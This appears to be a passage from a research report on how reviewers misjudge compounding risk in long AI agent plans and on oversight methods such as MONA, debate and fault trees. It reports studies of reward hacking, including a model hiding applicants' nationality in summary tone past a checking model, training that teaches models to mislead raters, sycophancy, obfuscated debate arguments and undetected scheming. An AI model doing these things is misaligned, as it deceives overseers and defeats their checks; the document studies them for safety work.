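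Other kinds of compounding also affect choices and estimates differently. A reviewer who expects wrong records to grow linearly will still prefer 7.5% growth per step to 15% over the same 40 steps, but will greatly underestimate the difference. But the correlation heuristic can reverse a choice. Suppose one agent's new faults fall steadily from eight a day to five over four weeks, while another's stay at four a day. If both agents repair three a day, the first ends with a backlog of 98 faults and the second with 28. A reviewer who expects the backlog to follow the number of new faults might choose the first agent because it seems to be improving.

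Reviewers might also be too cautious about single steps, which would offset their optimism about the whole plan. But a reviewer who averages would reach the long plan's true 67% only by believing that each step fails a third of the time, and would then be far too pessimistic about a ten-step plan. More moderate caution, such as taking ten percentage points off every step of both plans, wouldn't correct the reviewer's choice, because the long plan would still look better, at 89% to 85%.

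Caution would help if it grew with plan length, perhaps because each extra step gives a reviewer one more thing to worry about. People who used Planorama tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, so human raters might choose the short migration plan after all. For trivia questions, however, Balepur and colleagues found that AI judges preferred more steps. The direction of the error could therefore depend on whether a person or a model rates the plan.

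### How preferences become a reward

Developers commonly turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing things in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for plans A and B. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose each plan half the time. Developers adjust the rewards until the predictions match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. If 60% of raters choose the long plan, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether or not either plan works.

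Training then makes high-reward plans more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which training multiplies the odds of one plan over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model originally wrote the two migration plans equally often, after training it would write the long one 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

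A slight bias in raters can have a large effect on the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that moves raters from an even split between two plans to favouring one 53% of the time. With the same β, the trained model would write the favoured plan 77% of the time. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

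Adding raters helps only if their errors are independent. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better plan, a majority of 11 raters will choose it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority of 11 will be right only 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%.

Ferrara and colleagues include this bias in the formula. They give each rater a number, θ, which the formula adds to the reward of any response with a particular feature, such as a certain format. Each θ is the raters' average bias plus that rater's deviation from it. They prove that, with sufficient overlap between raters, the votes are enough to work out the deviations but not the average. If everyone's θ went up by one point and the true reward for the feature went down by one point, the formula would predict the same votes.

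They also tested how a bias shared by raters affects training. Sixty simulated raters, most of them biased, compared answers signed with different names. The model began by using the two kinds of signature equally often and ended with a 96% probability of using the favoured kind. A corrected training method removed 81 to 95% of this shift. With 227 real raters, training made answers longer, and the correction removed about half of the added length.

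A developer could apply this correction to the number of steps in a plan, but would first have to decide how long plans ought to be. Marking down long plans just for their length could do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length, but it also cites a study in which two ways of reducing that preference more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer. Plans are easier to check than most text, because a developer can run a sample of them to see whether the long ones deserve their rewards.

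Training amplifies good judgement too. For each question in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generated 64 answers that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others.

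By the same reasoning, training on plan ratings would improve plans wherever the better plan gets the higher reward. A few strong preferences can also outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 55% of raters choose the long plan in nine comparisons, but 90% reject it in the tenth because it contains an obviously dangerous step. The short plan would still get the higher reward on average.

### Evidence from trained models

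The best-known experiment on this question is now partly discredited. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, although it was hardly more often correct. People accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points.

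Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

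The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that people in a hurry can't check a long source either. The experiment is still poor evidence about training in which the model and the judge have the information they need. But it suggests what can happen when they don't, and people who review plans often lack important facts.

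*RLHS*, a later paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), shows more directly what can go wrong when raters judge before they know the outcome. The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using an AI model in place of human raters. For one version, the AI rater judged each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the rater first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase.

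Two hundred people then used the assistants. Those with the first version rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 after they learned whether their purchase met their needs, and 64% regretted their decision. The second version scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after, and 23% regretted their decision. The buyers' problem was false information, not a failure to combine risks. But showing raters the outcome may help with both problems, since a rater who sees how a plan turned out doesn't need to calculate its chance of success.

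In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The ratings came from ordinary users, who may be easier to please than trained raters.

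Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. If raters notice clumsy steps but not the combined risk of many good ones, training would remove the clumsy steps and leave the combined risk. The plans would then look better to raters, and the remaining problem would be harder to see.

None of these researchers trained a model on ratings of plans with different numbers of steps. A developer could run this experiment by asking raters to compare plans, training a model on their choices, and running plans the model wrote before and after training. The clearest sign of trouble would be if raters preferred the plans written after training but those plans failed more often, especially if they also had more steps.

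## Oversight by dividing the plan or by debate

A company can have a 40-step plan reviewed without asking anyone to estimate how likely all the steps are to succeed. A reviewer can approve the steps one at a time, several reviewers can each answer part of the question, or two AI systems can debate the plan until a person has only one point to settle. Each method gives people an easier job than judging the whole plan. But the plan is as risky as before, so another part of the decision process has to account for the combined risk.

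### Approving one step at a time

In stepwise approval, the agent proposes one step at a time, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it before the agent moves on. For a 40-step plan, this spares the reviewer from multiplying 40 probabilities but requires 40 decisions, some of which will be wrong.

Suppose a reviewer mistakenly rejects 2% of good steps, and a rejection ends the plan. A faultless 40-step migration then gets through with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the reviewer stops 55% of sound plans. This table shows how the share depends on the false alarm rate and the length of the plan:

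| Good steps wrongly rejected | Sound 10-step plans stopped | Sound 40-step plans stopped | Sound 120-step plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 11% |

A colleague can check each rejected step before the plan is stopped. If the colleague clears nine out of ten false alarms, the pair stops only 8% of sound 40-step plans. But if 1% of steps are faulty and the first reviewer catches 80% of those, the colleague will see about five false alarms for every two real faults, and might start clearing rejections out of habit.

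Catching 80% of the faults would raise the migration's chance of success from 67% to 92%, if the agent then did those steps correctly. Real reviewers may catch far fewer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Catching faults at that rate would raise the chance of success only to 71%.

Even a reviewer who judges each step perfectly needs a standard for approving it. A reviewer who accepts every step that is at least 99% likely to work would approve the original migration. For the migration to have a 95% chance of success, each of its 40 steps would have to be about 99.87% reliable. Whoever sets the standard needs to do this calculation, though the reviewer doesn't.

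Some risks also come only from a combination of steps. Suppose the agent saves its backup on the old database's server at step 1 and wipes that server at step 40. Making a backup is sensible, and so is wiping an old server after a migration. A reviewer who sees only the pending step would probably approve both, and the company would lose its backup. Showing the reviewer the full history would help only if they remembered at step 40 where the backup was.

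### Rewarding each step in training

Process supervision applies the same idea to training. Raters, or a model that stands in for them, score each step the agent takes as well as the final result. This gives the agent more detailed feedback, but combinations of steps can still be dangerous.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn a series of steps that each look good but together earn a high score in a way nobody wanted, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. At least two of the steps must be necessary for the high score, and neither can be enough by itself.

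Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary training favours actions that maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later ones, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops all the later rewards and maximises r₁ + A, where A is an overseer's rating of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

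Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it hadn't written.

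In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A second model that checked the summaries for references to nationality almost never flagged any. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model performed about as well as was possible without that information.

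The third task was a simple simulation with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera would end the task. An agent with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the agent trained with MONA didn't.

These results depend on how the overseer produces the ratings. In another version of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden hints came back because they led to better-scoring decisions. By contrast, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant served people better when its rater saw the outcome. Showing raters the outcome can correct their bad predictions, but it can also lead them to reward a trick they don't notice. Farquhar and colleagues would rather rely on predictions and use other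 methods to deal with single actions that mislead the rater.

MONA therefore relies on the judgement that people find difficult. Suppose the migration has 30 steps left, each with a 1% risk of failure. A fresh backup would take half an hour and save ten hours of repairs if any of those steps failed. The chance of at least one failure is 26%, so the backup would save 2.6 hours on average. An overseer who considers only the next step's risk would expect the backup to save six minutes and rate it a waste of time.

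Ordinary training might correct this mistake, because migrations without a backup would sometimes end badly and the agent would then get less reward. MONA removes that correction along with the incentive to cheat, so the agent would learn to skip the backup.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces the best possible agent if the ratings perfectly reflect each action's future value. They also added random errors to the ratings in the camera task and found that the agent could still do well without cheating if it looked a few steps further ahead. But they didn't test a consistent bias, such as ratings that are always too low for precautions.

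The overseer can use help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that ratings could come from a prediction market or even an entire research project, and a spreadsheet would be enough to value the backup. They also advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

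### Dividing the question

Another approach divides the question "Will this plan work?" into easier questions. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of an AI model. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, so that its copies can help with harder questions in the next round. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) note that the method relies on people to divide the questions, which may not work for tasks beyond human ability. A related method, recursive reward modelling, uses simpler reward models to help supervise more complex ones, and can pass errors from one level to the next.

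For the migration, 40 reviewers could each estimate the reliability of one step, and software could multiply the estimates. Nobody would average the steps by mistake, but small errors in the estimates would have a large effect on the result. If every step is 99% reliable and every reviewer says 99.5%, the software will report an 82% chance of success instead of 67%.

If half the reviewers estimate 0.5 percentage points too high and the rest 0.5 points too low, the result is still 67%. Shared errors therefore distort the result much more than individual ones do. Forty copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share errors.

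The steps may also depend on each other. A reviewer who sees only the step "convert dates" can't judge how reliable it is without knowing what the earlier steps assumed about the old database.

How much extra checks help also depends on whether they miss the same faults. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same faults.

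### When sound evidence adds up to too much confidence

Bowkis and colleagues think that treating connected evidence as independent could lead a developer to release a dangerous AI system. They consider a future where AI agents do much of the research into whether the next AI model is safe, and someone has to combine the results into an overall assessment. Even if every paper is correct and states its uncertainty accurately, the overall assessment could be far too confident.

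In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. To see how much the shared theory could matter, suppose there was a 10% chance of scheming before the research, each paper had a 50% chance of detecting scheming if it was there, and there were no false alarms. If the papers are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 9,000.

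Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, none of the papers could detect scheming. The chance of scheming after the same ten results is then about one in 46, nearly 200 times higher. This can happen even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

Papers can share weaknesses because the agents that wrote them had the same training, the human reviewers have the same biases, or the field uses the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. They argue that existing methods of dividing a question offer no good way to recombine uncertain, connected answers. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

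One suggestion is to reduce the amount of evidence people have to combine. An agent would produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of the whole collection of original papers. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how well the new studies summarized the originals. People could examine a few studies more closely than hundreds, but the new studies could still repeat an assumption that all the originals shared.

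The migration's reviewers face a smaller version of this problem. If the agent ran all its checks on a copy of the database that was missing last week's orders, it could report that the row counts match, the totals agree and the test queries work, and none of these checks would reveal the gap. Reviewers could mistake the three results for three separate reasons for confidence.

### Debate over a single flaw

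"AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides which is right. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large piece of software and another criticises it. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function line by line, and the dispute narrows to one line that uses a code library. The judge then only needs to check which version of the library is installed.

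Debate suits plans in which every step has to work, because one proven flaw is enough to reject them. If the alleged flaw is that the old orders table stores local time, the judge can check that table without reviewing the other 39 steps. A critic can be useful even without an opponent, since a model that only lists possible flaws could also turn a difficult forecast into a few factual questions.

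A critic can help much less when every step will probably work. Suppose the main danger is a 1% chance that the connection drops during each of the migration's steps. The plan has a 33% chance of failing, but the critic has no mistake to point to, and any step the judge examines will look fine.

The debaters could argue about the risk of each step instead, but small differences between their estimates would decide the outcome. If the plan's defender says each step is 99.9% reliable and the critic says 99%, the migration has a 96% chance of success by the defender's estimate and 67% by the critic's. A judge would need to know a lot about database connections to tell who is right.

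*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this difficulty in debates between people about physics problems. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement at the points where the argument ended was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

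How a debate is scored also matters. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the correct answer wins, the dishonest one will win 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on a logarithmic scale by how much probability they gave to the right answer. The honest debater loses by 0.02 points when the claim is true but wins by 5.3 points when it is false, so honesty is the better strategy on average over many debates. This scoring doesn't help a judge who has to decide about one plan without knowing what will happen.

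### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a more serious problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and state for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell the judge which, and a range picked at random will almost certainly contain no factor.

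Such arguments don't require a special kind of problem. Barnes and Christiano describe a method that divides a false claim into two smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, without either debater knowing which one. The dishonest debater then keeps dividing the smaller claims. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

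The judge can't distrust every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says a mistake is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

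A debater may be unable to write out the whole argument in advance for the opponent to search. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

Someone can check all forty steps of a short migration plan, so an agent can't hide a visible flaw in it this way. But it could hide one in thousands of lines of code written for those steps. Training that rewards winning arguments makes this more likely, because an agent could learn to produce such code without deliberately trying to deceive anyone.

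### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in response, in which one debater, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones. The other debater, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A person judges only the last and simplest claim.

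The prover can no longer win just because the estimator can't find the flaw. If one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to show that one of these numbers is wrong, and will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error will be about one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains very little by hiding flaws.

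The protocol also has to check whether the estimates for the smaller claims fit the estimate for the larger one. An earlier summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), gave this job to the judge. For the migration, the judge might have to decide whether ten steps at 99% each are consistent with a 90% chance that all ten work, which people tend to get wrong. In the full protocol, software can do this check by drawing random outcomes for the smaller claims and working out what they imply for the larger one.

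Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator with about as much computing power as a dishonest prover can, on average, keep the prover from gaining much. However, the computation needed grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round, so the prover can introduce only a few at a time.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't greatly affect the main one. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main claim's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how unstable the argument is. The first version of the paper had a mistake in this definition that affected the main theorem, and the researchers corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

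Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. This makes ρ equal to 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

A plan in which every step must work is far less stable. If any of 40 steps can ruin the migration, ρ is 40, because a 1% risk at each step can add up to a 40% risk for the plan if no two steps fail together. Repeatedly halving the plan doesn't avoid this. Each division has a ρ of 2, and it takes six divisions to reach single steps, so the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows to roughly 2⁶, or 64, which is no better than checking all 40 steps.

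The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments. The estimator can lower every estimate slightly, and the small reductions add up to serious doubt about the whole plan. The protocol might therefore reject a sound plan because no step is certain. A human reviewer might make the opposite mistake and approve a risky plan because each step looks safe.

Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on the 2025 summary. Barnes wrote that, under the definition of stability at the time, the protocol excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes also thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original report on obfuscated arguments.

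The prover can sometimes avoid the problem with a different kind of argument. The agent could rehearse the migration on a copy of the database, restore a backup and compare a sample of old and new records, rather than defend each of the 40 steps. If five independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right 99% of the time, while a conclusion that requires all five to be right will hold only 59% of the time.

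This works only if the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't settle whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. The ten papers on scheming suggest that this could be hard even for experts.

The first attempt to train models with the protocol failed. Guan and Hou used it to train small versions of Llama, Meta's open model, to answer questions about long texts. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the main one, and in an example from a trained model, the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%. Neither debater learned reliably. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models had between one and eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and their debates were too short to test for hidden flaws.

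*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)* outlines how a developer could use such a protocol to argue that an AI system is safe. The argument depends on good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, and it covers only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake does great harm. Most of the migration might meet that condition, but deleting the old database wouldn't.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

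All these methods rely on human judgement at some point, and the person judging often knows what the AI system has concluded. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how knowing the system's conclusion affects people's ability to check an answer.

In a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. A later reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent no messages at all. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

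Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would raise their scores without any real checking, and would stop working as oversight once the model knew more than they did about everything. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. In the other half of the experiment, about long stories that people had no time to read, the number of messages made no clear difference.

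In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69% of the time. A second group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate, and was right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

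Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people could have done just as well by accepting all of them.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research was somewhat informative. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as proof that the model was right. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

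The list may have failed partly because its questions were poor. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The participants also weren't specialists, the models are now old, and neither experiment included a debate with several rounds. Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about stronger methods. However, they knew of no published test in which such a method helped human judges do better than they would by simply seeing a leading model's own best answer.

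The same habit could make someone too confident after spot-checking a long plan. Suppose a reviewer thoroughly checks ten of the migration's 40 steps and finds them all sound. If each of the other 30 still has a 1% risk, the chance of success has risen only from 67% to 74%.

Ideally, the judge wouldn't know which answer the AI system favours. That is hard with a plan, because the agent proposed it and presumably expects it to work. The company could come closer to this ideal by asking the agent for two different plans and telling it not to recommend either.

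## Tools that help a reviewer see compounding risk

A spreadsheet can multiply 40 step reliabilities exactly, which removes the arithmetic mistake most people make in their heads. The reviewer still has to estimate how reliable the step "convert dates and currencies" is, and notice that the plan never mentions time zones. Those tasks need other aids, and each introduces its own errors.

### Calculators and what to put in them

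For the 40-step migration, a calculator gives an 82% chance of success if each step is 99.5% reliable and 45% if each is 98% reliable. Few people could tell from a written plan which reliability is closer to the truth, so the calculator should accept a range of reliabilities and return a range of success rates. Even a range as wide as 45% to 82% would stop a reviewer from approving the plan as 99% safe.

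The company's own logs are probably the best source of estimates. Ten past migrations with 30 tables each provide 300 table copies. Even if all 300 worked, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, because a step that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 300 times in a row. The logs contain only ten examples of each step that happens once per migration, such as pointing the website at the new database.

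Experts can fill the gaps, but their ranges tend to be too narrow. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, review experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right number. Between 20% and 50% of the right numbers fell outside those ranges, when only 2% should have. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges did.

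The result also depends on which failure rate the reviewer enters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed recorded agent runs in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. In software tasks, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. If those rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. A reviewer who entered that average would get a 14% chance of 40 correct steps in a row. The right input is 3.0%, which gives a 30% chance, because the average also counts errors that follow an earlier error.

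The calculator also needs a field for recovery. After a first mistake, the software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, which would raise a 40-step plan's chance of success from 30% to about 80%. Agents working in a computer terminal made a mistake on 5.3% of the steps that followed a correct one, and recovered only 19% of the time. The same calculation gives them a 28% chance of completing a 40-step plan. These results are rough because Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery figures as directional, but the difference between the two kinds of work is large.

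For errors that multiply, the calculator should take the growth and repair rates and show a doubling time, because Schonger and Sele found that people were much less biased when they saw growth expressed that way.

### Fault trees and missing branches

A calculator works only on the failures someone has thought of. A fault tree is a diagram for listing them. It starts with the outcome to avoid and branches down to the events that could cause it. Where branches meet, a gate shows how the events below it combine. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. If the events are independent, the probability of the result is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… for an OR gate and p₁ × p₂ × … for an AND gate.

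For the migration, the outcome to avoid might be losing orders for good. That happens only if the copy is incomplete, the comparison misses the gap, and the backup doesn't work. If the chances of these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But if the backup is on the server that the agent wipes at the end, the backup will be gone, and the chance of losing orders for good rises to 2%.

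In a common-mode failure, one event defeats several protections at once. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables for different safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. A fault tree makes such failures easier to look for because a reviewer can ask at each AND gate whether one event could cause everything below it.

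The US nuclear industry turned to this kind of analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). NASA relied mainly on qualitative methods until the Challenger disaster showed that they were not enough.

The danger is that a tree can look complete when it isn't. In 1978, Slovic and colleagues tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three branches missing. The failures from the missing branches should have moved to "other", but most didn't:

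| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starter, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starter, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The last column comes from people of the same kind who saw the full tree. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and did somewhat better than the students, but they still gave "other" only half what it should have had. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened tree but did not fully correct for it.

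In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also thought the total risk of the car not starting was lower. This seems to conflict with the flea-bite experiments, where extra detail made an infection seem less likely. The results may differ because the flea-bite participants already knew the total risk, while the people with fault trees had to estimate it from the branches.

An agent that lists five risks but leaves out the time zones could make a plan look safer without saying anything false. A format like Waypoint's, which sets out the plan's assumptions, may have the same problem if it omits the most important one. Reviewers could write their own list before they read the agent's. The company could also use past failures to estimate how much risk the lists miss. If the risks on earlier lists accounted for only 60% of later failures, a tree's 10% risk estimate should be raised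 to about 17%.

### Simulators and trial runs

A simulator lets a reviewer try different numbers and see the results. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (Kumar and Dutt, 2018) tested one on the carbon dioxide problem, in which people draw the emissions that would produce a given concentration. Half of the 60 students could use a simulator while they worked. These students entered emissions and removals for each decade, and the simulator showed the resulting concentration within two seconds.

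With the simulator, 30% of students drew emissions that followed the concentration, compared with 60% of those without it. The share who let the concentration level off without making emissions equal removals fell from 90% to 43%. Students used the simulator only three times on average, so this is a large improvement, but about four in ten still got the basic principle wrong even though the answer was available on the screen.

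Having the simulator available during the task seems to matter. In another of Kumar and Dutt's experiments, students who practised with the simulator for one round and then did the drawing without it did no better than students who had played Tetris. Two rounds of practice on varied problems did help. A reviewer should therefore have the tool open during the review, not just during training. For a backlog of faults, a spreadsheet is enough. The reviewer enters the number of new faults and repairs per day, and the spreadsheet shows the backlog and a sentence stating whether it is growing.

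A simulator contains only what its designers put in, so the company can learn more by restoring last night's backup to a spare server and letting the agent run the whole migration there. The reviewer can then see how many exceptions each table produces and whether a join duplicates the orders.

How much one trial reveals depends on the kind of error. A false belief about time zones affects every run, so one trial will expose it if someone compares times in the old and new tables. But dropped connections happen at random, so a clean trial may have been lucky. Even after ten clean trials in a row, the true success rate could be as low as 74%.

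The agent may also act differently on the real database than it did in the trial. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) notes that agents playing the beer game can make different decisions from one run to the next even when demand and stocks are identical. The company could save the commands from a successful trial and run exactly those on the real database. The agent then can't introduce a new mistake, but it also can't adapt if the real database has changed since the copy was made.

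Some effects never show up in a copy of the system. Customers don't place orders on the spare server while the agent is moving tables, and the payment company's systems aren't part of it. Other effects appear only after the trial ends. If the accounts department runs a monthly report that still reads the old database, the problem won't show up in a one-day trial unless someone runs the report by hand.

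Even a test that passes may not have checked what it was meant to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tested its connection to an outside service. Every test passed, but the tests had reused saved responses and never contacted the service.

### Asking a language model for the forecast

A reviewer might ask a language model how the errors will grow instead of using a spreadsheet. Current models handle textbook versions of these problems well. One puzzle asks when plants on a lake covered half of it, if their area doubles every day and they cover the whole lake after ten days. The answer is nine days, but many people say five. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, fewer than 40% of people solved problems of this type. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) found that GPT-3 made similar mistakes to people on such problems,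 while ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them.

Models also do fairly well on stocks and flows. Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three models the exams from a university course on the subject (*Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*). ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the average of the 28 students on both exams, and DeepSeek came close to it overall.

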